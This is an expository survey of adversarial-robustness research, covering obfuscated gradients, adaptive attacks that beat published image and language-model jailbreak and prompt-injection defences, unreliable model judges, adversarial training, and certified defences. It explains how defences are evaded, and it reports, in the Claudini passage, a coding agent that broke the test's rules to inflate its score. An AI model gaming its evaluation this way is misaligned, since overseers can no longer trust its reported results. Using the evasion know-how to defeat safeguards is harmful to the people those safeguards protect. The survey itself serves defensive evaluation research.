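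Gradient masking removes the information an attack needs to find a model's mistakes but leaves the mistakes in place. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes gradient masking, and distinguish three ways this happens.

In the simplest case, part of the defence has no useful gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so the gradient there is zero and projected gradient descent makes no progress. But under the common limit of 8/255, about 0.031, an attacker can still raise the 0.52 pixel to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, so the rounding turns a change of 0.031 into a change of 0.1.

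Athalye and colleagues get round this with an approximation. Write g for the rounding step and f for the classifier behind it. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker can use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker applies the rounding when computing the model's answer and ignores it when computing the gradient. This makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but they still move in a useful direction.

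Other defences make random changes to the image or the network, so that a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average over many choices:

∇ₓ E[fᵣ(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ fᵣᵢ(x)

Here rᵢ is the i-th random draw and n is the number of draws. One defence randomly switched off units in the network. Its designers had tested it with a single step along a single random gradient, but an attack using ten draws per step reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

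Finally, some defences process an image repeatedly before classifying it. This amounts to a very deep network, so the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control as it passes back through the steps. An attacker can often solve this problem by approximating the whole process, as with the rounding.

### From nine defences to thirteen

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the threat model its designers had chosen. The table lists four of the defences.

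| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, a coarse code for pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, the strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the image first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Madry's form of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients. It kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims.

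They also list five warning signs of a masked gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.

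Each of these signs would be impossible if the attack were working properly, because a stronger attacker can always do what a weaker one does. Thermometer encoding showed one of them in its designers' own results. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80 per cent accuracy under white-box attack but only 67 per cent on images prepared against another model. The adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 30 per cent, less than adversarial training achieves alone.

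Researchers then began to treat the list as a conclusive test, though Athalye and colleagues had said it might not be complete. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that it misses some cases, particularly among defences that inject random noise. The evaluation of a defence is faulty if the defence shows any of the listed signs, and may be faulty even if it shows none.

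Testing did improve. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no defences were tested against an adaptive attack in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one. The designers of twelve agreed that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply to the first message.

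The problem was mostly one of method, since the successful attacks used only well-known tools. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence and called it adaptive without changing it to suit their own. Others had made the attack too complicated. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers, often because a complex defence had only one or two parts that mattered. They conclude only that the published tests failed to support the ideas behind these defences, not that the ideas are worthless.

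### One minus sign

Carlini's work on Sabre, a defence published at a top computer security conference in 2024, shows how little these lessons had spread. Sabre filters an image before classifying it, and its designers claimed it was three times as robust as the best earlier defence.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) began with results that could not be right. The defence's designers reported about 92.7 per cent accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn any picture into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On a set of speech recordings, reported accuracy rose from 83.6 per cent without an attack to 95.7 per cent with one.

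The first cause was a bug in the test. The designers had applied the gradient approximation described above to a filter that already had a good gradient, which made the gradient worse. Changing that line of code cut accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10. The designers then added a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the mistakes almost everywhere, and Carlini broke that version too. He broke a third version, in which the rounding made the gradient zero, by ignoring the rounding during the attack.

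In the fourth version, the designers' own attack raised accuracy to 100 per cent. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, which reversed its direction, and accuracy fell to 4 per cent. In a talk that year, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he showed the demonstration again from a recording. Accuracy was 92 per cent with no attack, 100 per cent under the designers' attack, and 5 per cent with the minus sign added. He doesn't explain why the gradient pointed backwards.

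The designers replied that they had understood "adaptive" to mean choosing the strongest of several existing attacks for each input. They considered attacks made specifically for Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. Carlini objects that a defence against a fixed list of attacks is of little use, since anyone can study the defence once it is published. More broadly, he worries that reviewers accepted this paper even though researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about testing anything else in the field.

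### Twelve defences for language models

Most designers of language-model defences initially tested them only against a static set of known attacks, or against a general-purpose search such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call this strictly worse than the state of adversarial-example research a decade earlier.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using four families of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red-teaming (people trying to break a system to test it). For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most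 of the twelve.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change only the prompt, to help the model separate the user's request from untrusted text. Against these, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1 per cent with fixed attacks and above 95 per cent with their search. For MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from a published 2 per cent to 96 per cent. PIGuard did best among the detectors, with a rate of 71 per cent.

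These headline figures combine results from different models. The 1 per cent figure comes from applying Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model whose training already made it resistant to the fixed attack. The next table gives results for two general-purpose models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings. The "Fixed" figures come from one ready-made attack included with the benchmark, and the others come from the automated search.

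| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
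| MELON, which runs the model twice and compares | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns give the strongest evidence against fixed tests. The ready-made attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so any defence added and tested on the benchmark would have got a perfect score. The search succeeded in three-quarters of the undefended cases. Spotlighting reduced that to 47 per cent, a real improvement if it holds up, but Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate again.

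The PIGuard detector got a better result, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent.

MELON provides a direct test of Kerckhoffs's principle, because it relies partly on a hidden instruction that attackers aren't supposed to know about. With Llama 3.3 as the model, the search succeeded 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of the defence, and still succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no knowledge of it.

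Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, since they used different tests for different defences. They also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. The result therefore applies to defences that depend on a model or a detector recognising an attack.

### How much comes from simply trying again?

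Unlike a fixed list of attacks, an adaptive attacker can use knowledge of the defence and make more than one attempt. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tried to measure how much the extra attempts contribute. They used a small language model as the attacker, gave it ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests, and compared its success rate with that of a fixed benchmark. Against Qwen 2.5, an open model, with no defence, the benchmark's success rate was 34.0 per cent and the adaptive attacker's was 74.3 per cent. With the strongest defence, which hardens the prompt and checks every answer, the rates were 9.7 and 45.0 per cent.

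The attacker's success rate on its first attempt was within 7 percentage points of the benchmark's. Most of the increase came on later attempts, and most of that increase remained when the attacker couldn't see the model's replies and learned only that each attempt had failed. In that condition, the attacker still defeated the strongest defence on 41 of 100 requests.

Repeated attempts alone could account for the whole increase from 9.7 to 45 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 9.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.903¹⁰, or 64 per cent. The observed 45 per cent is lower, presumably because some requests are much harder than others.

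This attacker was also weaker than Kerckhoffs's principle requires, because it had no information about which defence it faced, so the figures are better read as a minimum. Even so, on the second model, Llama 3.1, the fixed benchmark ranked two of the defences in the wrong order, and someone using it only to choose between them would have picked the worse one.

Fixed benchmarks also go out of date. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried two older collections of harmful requests but set them aside because the undefended models already refused about 98 per cent or more of the prompts. A defence tested on those collections would have looked nearly perfect even if it did nothing.

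### Who decides whether an attack worked?

An attack on an image classifier is easy to check, because the model either labels a picture of a cat as a cat or doesn't. Carlini points out in his talk that nobody has written down a comparable function for harmful text, such as one that returns 1 whenever a model provides instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. An automated attack also needs a score that improves gradually as it gets closer to succeeding, so researchers use substitutes, such as how likely the model is to begin by agreeing. But a model can agree and then say nothing useful, or give dangerous help without the expected opening.

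Most researchers score finished answers with a model judge, a language model or classifier that decides whether each answer is harmful. Judges make mistakes, and an attack that searches for a high score will find them. When Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against one defence, the attacker learned to raise its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models, so the higher score was no evidence about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

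Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, unintentionally provide another example. One of their successful attacks starts as a request for help downloading from a piracy site without being noticed. A second model rewrites the request nine times, eventually turning it into a question about how to download and share open-source software. The target model gives an ordinary, legal answer, and the judge marks it unsafe. The judge receives only the final request and the answer, so it cannot detect that the original aim has disappeared. Bayoumi and colleagues noticed the same drift in their attacker. They instructed the attacker to keep to the original aim and used a judge that compares each answer with that aim.

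Such errors accumulate when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2 per cent of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. Over ten attempts, a model that never gives a harmful answer has an 18 per cent chance of being marked as failing at least once. Over a hundred attempts, the chance is 87 per cent. More attempts make a test more realistic but require a more accurate judge. The judge may also mark harmful answers as harmless, which hides successful attacks, so subtracting a constant from the measured success rate won't correct it.

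Closed models are harder to test because a company can change the model or the filters around it without telling anyone. An attack's success rate therefore applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. If an attack later stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the weakness, blocked that particular text or replaced the model. They also can't rerun an old defence against a new attack, the method Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues used to correct earlier claims about defences for image models.

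There is no agreed way to add up different harms. Most tests report the share of requests that succeeded and count an insulting paragraph the same as working instructions for a weapon, so two models with the same score may pose very different dangers.

### Measuring robustness by the attacker's computation

The success rate also doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, both have a success rate of 100 per cent after ten attempts. In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues proposed measuring how much computation an attacker needs, by analogy with the work factor in cryptography, which is the effort needed to break a cipher.

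For a transformer with N parameters that processes L tokens, the cost is roughly

C ≈ 2NL

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. They count these operations for the target model, for any model that helps the attacker, and for the judge. Computing a gradient costs about twice as much again. They then increase the number of attempts and plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent. Their main measure is the computation at which that share reaches 50 per cent.

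They tested three existing attacks with up to ten steps each. The table gives the computation needed to reach a 50 per cent success rate, in TFLOPs (trillions of operations), with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
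| Same, after imitating example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Same, after training on comparisons | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Same, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
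| Qwen 3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen 3 4B SafeRL, with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
| Qwen 3 8B, attacked by transfer | not reached (15%) | not tested | not tested |

(8B means 8 billion parameters.)

A sensible attacker uses the attack that needs the least compute, which is the ready-made templates in every row with more than one attack. Against templates, the extra safety training of SafeRL raised the compute needed for an attack only from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. It also made the model easier to break by gradient search, which Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute to training on attacks in ordinary language. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after its first stage of further training and became easier in the later stages. The success rates show much of this, but not how much less compute the templates need.

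The proposal conflicts with a rule that Athalye and colleagues set out in 2018, that a test should not artificially limit the attacker's computation. They argued that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers have budgets and that making attacks expensive enough could deter them.

Both positions make sense, but the measured attacks need far too little computing time to deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues' gradient attacks took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics card for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. Guessing a 128-bit cipher key, by comparison, would take about 10³⁸ attempts. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that computational difficulty does not protect a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can break in a day.

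The measure also favours larger models simply because they are larger. Gradient search took 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen 2.5 model as on the smallest, but the largest also has about 15 times as many parameters, and each search step takes more compute on a larger model even if that model is no harder to fool. The defender also needs the extra compute every time somebody uses the model.

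Some of the numbers need caution. "Not reached" means not reached within ten steps, whereas GCG normally runs for 500. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, processes at least 1,800 tokens per verdict, so by the formula above each verdict should take about 29 TFLOPs, yet several totals in the table are smaller than that. Ehghaghi and colleagues also report a second measure, average efficiency, but their printed formula gives a plain average success rate, while their table shows success per TFLOP.

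Ehghaghi and colleagues also describe the transfer test inconsistently. In their description of the models, they prepare the attack on Tulu 3 8B after its training on comparisons. Their results, main table, figure and appendix all list Qwen 2.5 0.5B instead, so the small model is very probably the right one. This affects the meaning of the 15 per cent in the last row, because attacks on the small Qwen model succeed almost immediately, and an attack that stops at its first success there has had little chance to become strong. The result shows that an attack that took very little effort can sometimes transfer, but not how well a serious attempt would do.

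Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no adaptive attacks, that their judge is unreliable and that they count all harms equally. Measuring computation as well as the success rate helps to compare attacks, but it can't replace testing a defence against an attack designed for it.

### Do automated attackers match people?

For image classifiers, people hardly ever search for adversarial examples by hand. They think about the defence, then write a program to find them. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for a language-model defence. Automated text attacks are slower and less reliable, and people with no special tools often do better.

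Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search. They ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants broke every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because it compares up to several hundred of them with a single run of the search, and the search's results vary a lot between runs. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. On the other hand, participants weren't told whether a defence was in place, so they had less information than a fully adaptive attacker. In late 2025, then, automated search was roughly as good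 as a strong individual but much less successful than a large group.

The success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence, because different people took part in different challenges and put in different amounts of effort. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded against the PromptGuard detector and only 9.3 per cent succeeded with no detector, though the detector can hardly have helped the attackers.

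Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) provides a partial counterexample. It describes a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from parts of earlier attacks. In a trial on 24 image defences, the tool found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples than the standard automatic test on ten of them, and did at least about as well on the rest.

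AI agents can now do more of the work of designing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 existing attack programs and had them write better ones. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens text for harmful content, the best new program succeeded on 80 per cent of 40 unseen requests, compared with 47.5 per cent for the best existing one. Against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, the best new programs succeeded every time, while the best earlier automated method reached 82 per cent even after tuning. The agents had developed those programs on other models and for a different task, so the programs were better general attacks rather than attacks adapted to this defence.

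These results show that agents can outdo earlier automated attacks, including ones that people designed. The researchers didn't compare the agents with human red-teamers, so we can't conclude that agents match people. All the attacks needed full access to the target model, which the competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study did not have.

Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing ideas. When one agent started with a single known attack, its best program had a loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full collection. The same researchers cite a 2025 benchmark in which the best agents broke 21 per cent of real image defences from published research code, but 75 per cent of defences written as exercises.

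*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least have to survive attacks from such agents. This would be cheap enough to become routine, and it would have caught errors like those in Sabre if the agent had been free to change the test code. The agents would also need supervision. After running out of real improvements, one began to break the rules of the test, for instance by allowing itself longer attack texts than the others had. Its reported score improved, but the attack did no better on requests it hadn't seen.

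## Adversarial training, guarantees and detectors

Adversarial training attacks a model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked inputs. It is the most widely studied defence for image classifiers, and the version by Madry's group was one of the few whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not refute in 2018. Its objective is short:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

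θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a training input with correct label y, δ is the attacker's change to x, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst allowed change to each input. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on those worst-case inputs.

Nobody can compute the true maximum for a deep network, so each training step approximates it with an attack:

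1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each image against the network as it currently stands, starting from a random point within ε and taking several steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Keep the correct labels, and compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the parameters.
4. Move the parameters a small step down that gradient, and discard the attacked images.

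The next batch meets a slightly different network, so it needs fresh attacks.

Step 3 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which attack would be best. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. At the worst-case image, a tiny move within the permitted region can't raise the loss, so only the parameters' direct effect on the loss matters. The theorem assumes that the network is smooth and that the attack finds the permitted image with the highest loss. Neither assumption holds here, but in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

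### From one step to several

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version that needed less computation. They trained on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for the same image after a single step of the fast gradient sign method. Their maxout network's error on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Networks trained with random noise of similar size instead still got 86 to 90 per cent of the attacked digits wrong. When the adversarially trained network did misclassify an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

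Attacks prepared on the original network caused a 19.6 per cent error rate on the new one, slightly more than attacks prepared on the new network itself. This looks suspicious in hindsight, because a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is one warning sign of a masked gradient.

A network can pass a one-step test without becoming robust, because training can lower the loss at the point the step reaches and leave it high elsewhere in the permitted region. When Madry's group trained networks on one-step attacks with a large ε, the networks learned to resist those attacks but had no robustness to projected gradient descent and did poorly on ordinary images.

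Madry's group used a stronger attack and a larger network. For CIFAR-10, they trained against seven steps of projected gradient descent from a random start, with ε at 8/255, and made the network's layers ten times as wide. The network has to be larger because the boundary between classes must go around a small box of possible images instead of a single point. A small network trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class.

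| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Seven steps, prepared on an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |
| Seven steps, prepared on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| One step, full access | 56.1% |
| Seven steps, full access | 50.0% |
| Twenty steps, full access | 45.8% |

This time, as expected, stronger attacks did more damage. On MNIST, where ε was 0.3, accuracy was 93.2 per cent against an attack with one run of 40 steps and 89.3 per cent against one with 20 runs of 100 steps. However, the protection holds only within the bound used in training, and accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply when the attack's ε slightly exceeded 0.3.

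The main practical drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. With ten attack steps, the usual number, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Researchers have therefore kept trying to make one-step training work, but it is still prone to a sudden collapse called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast method avoided collapse in only half of its runs. With a safeguard added, all four runs avoided collapse and reached 50.45 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. Only a multi-step method that used several times as much computation did better in that comparison.

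### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also records a lower accuracy for a model when someone finds a stronger attack on it. The table gives selected entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026.

| Year | What the model used | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
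| n/a | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | Madry's adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled data | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their model first in June 2026. A later entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same model after training. It scores 75.28 per cent against standard AutoAttack but 73.10 per cent against an attack that approximates the gradient of that operation, so the apparent gain came from a masked gradient. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks MeanSparse as the most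 robust model because he uses the standard AutoAttack score.

The record took a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, and Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million more. Training the classifier, which only sorts thumbnail pictures into ten classes, took over 10²¹ operations. That is roughly a fortieth of the computation used to train the language model Llama 7B, which they estimate at about 4 × 10²² operations using a rule of thumb.

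Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on these images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap was 17.5 points. The gap is much smaller for the best models. The record holder is only about one point less accurate on ordinary images than the leaderboard's ordinarily trained network, although this slightly understates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, since the ordinary network was trained without the synthetic images.

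More computation won't close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90 per cent robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times what the record model used. In a small study, they then showed attacked images to people and estimated that people also score about 90 per cent, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer look like their original label. Such images are a poor test of a classifier. Although the best model is 26 points short of a perfect score, it is only about 16 points short of human performance. Researchers chose the limit of 8/255 because it should leave the subject of a picture unchanged, but it doesn't always do so.

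### Randomised smoothing

High robust accuracy means only that known attacks failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the bound can alter the answer. In 2019, exact checking methods could handle only moderate-sized networks, up to about 100,000 internal units. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that does not require examining the network's internals.

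Take any classifier f. To classify an image x, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, run f, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose straight-line length is less than

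R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If f is less consistent, with p_A at 0.8 and p_B at 0.2, R falls to 0.42.

The proof for two classes is easy to picture. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and an attacker who adds δ moves the centre of the cloud. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f can't treat them very differently. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for that f the probability of the original answer after the attack is

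Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With the same numbers, a change of length 1 leaves a probability of about 0.63, which is still a majority. A change of length 1.2 leaves 0.47, so the answer can flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size. The price is computation and accuracy. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. To be 99.9 per cent sure that p_A is at least 0.99, the defender needs nearly 700 runs on one image, all with the same answer. The classifier also has to work on noisy images, which costs accuracy, as the ImageNet results show:

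| σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small compared with the usual ImageNet test, where a change of 4/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 6. Certificates also exist for the largest change to any one pixel, but they too come with lower accuracy. One certified model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64 per cent, so the proven figure is nearly exact, but the model classifies only 44.73 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

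### What one can prove about text

Smoothing carries over to text if the noise hides or replaces whole tokens. The bound then limits how many tokens the attacker may change. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, work this out for a detector of harmful requests. Suppose the noise hides each token with probability β, and the detector flags a request with probability p_A under that noise. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the probability of a flag is still at least

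p_A − (1 − β^d)

because the noise hides all d replacements with probability β^d, and in those cases the attack makes no difference. Suppose the system rejects a request when this probability is at least one half. If the noise hides nine-tenths of the words and the detector still flags the request 90 per cent of the time, the guarantee covers four replaced tokens. If the noise hides half the words, the guarantee covers only one, even for a detector that never misses. So the detector gets a useful guarantee only if it can recognise a harmful request from a few scattered words.

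Chen and colleagues' experiments used noise that replaces tokens with random ones, which gives guarantees at least as strong when the detector is equally consistent. A detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. When the attacker could change only tokens in a region added at the end of the request, a detector built on Llama 3 8B reached 6.41. The attack texts found by search in the same study are 20 tokens long.

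Better mathematics would only partly help, because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Chen and colleagues point out that a request may be harmful only because it combines an action with a target. Removing both changes just two pieces of information but makes the request harmless, so a good detector should change its output. An attacker can also rephrase the whole request, changing every token but keeping the meaning, and a certificate that covers changes to two or six tokens doesn't cover this.

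Other certificates restrict where the attack may be. The "erase-and-check" method of *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the first d deletions restores the original request, and the filter catches it as reliably as it would without an attack. This guarantee is stronger than what smoothing offers for this case, since smoothing needs a majority of versions to look harmful. But every extra check adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt, and the guarantee does not cover rephrased requests.

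SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the answers. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change, and offered a probabilistic guarantee instead. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a random subset of the meaningful tokens, which leads to the same trade-off as hiding them. If two of 20 such tokens have been altered, a random subset of five excludes both 55 per cent of the time, while a subset of fifteen does so only 5 per cent of the time. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that the guarantees of SmoothLLM and erase-and-check don't apply when an attack breaks their assumptions about its location or fragility, and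 that the system is then only as safe as the underlying model.

Another kind of guarantee limits average risk. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the safety risk of generated text and adjusts which tokens it chooses to stay within the bound. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds how often a model that screens requests misses an attack, provided future requests come from the same distribution as the labelled examples used to set up the model. This is the stationarity assumption again, and the paper states that the bound doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

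### Ten detectors of adversarial images

A defender can try to detect and reject adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Some used a second network trained to recognise altered images. Others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's internal activity, or checked whether blurring the image or randomly switching off units changed the classifier's answer.

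Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attack that was not designed to evade them. One detector read the classifier's inner layers and caught 99 per cent of the simple attacks its designers had used. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81 per cent and flagged 28 per cent of ordinary images.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked each detector directly. For several, they joined it to the classifier to make one network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score is

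(D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)

The classifier and detector can be treated as a single classifier with an extra class, which gets the highest score when the detector flags an image. Otherwise, one of the ordinary classes gets the highest score. An attacker can therefore fool both the classifier and the detector by using the usual gradient attack to make a chosen ordinary class score highest. On MNIST, this succeeded every time against one detector and needed changes only about 10 per cent larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

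All ten detectors failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector relied on the fact that existing attacks happened to change the border pixels of MNIST images, which are nearly always black. This had looked like a real statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial digits.

The most successful detector ran the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it mostly failed, because the combined function was hard to optimise. In a second attack, they searched for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be five times as large as for an undefended network, but people still couldn't see them.

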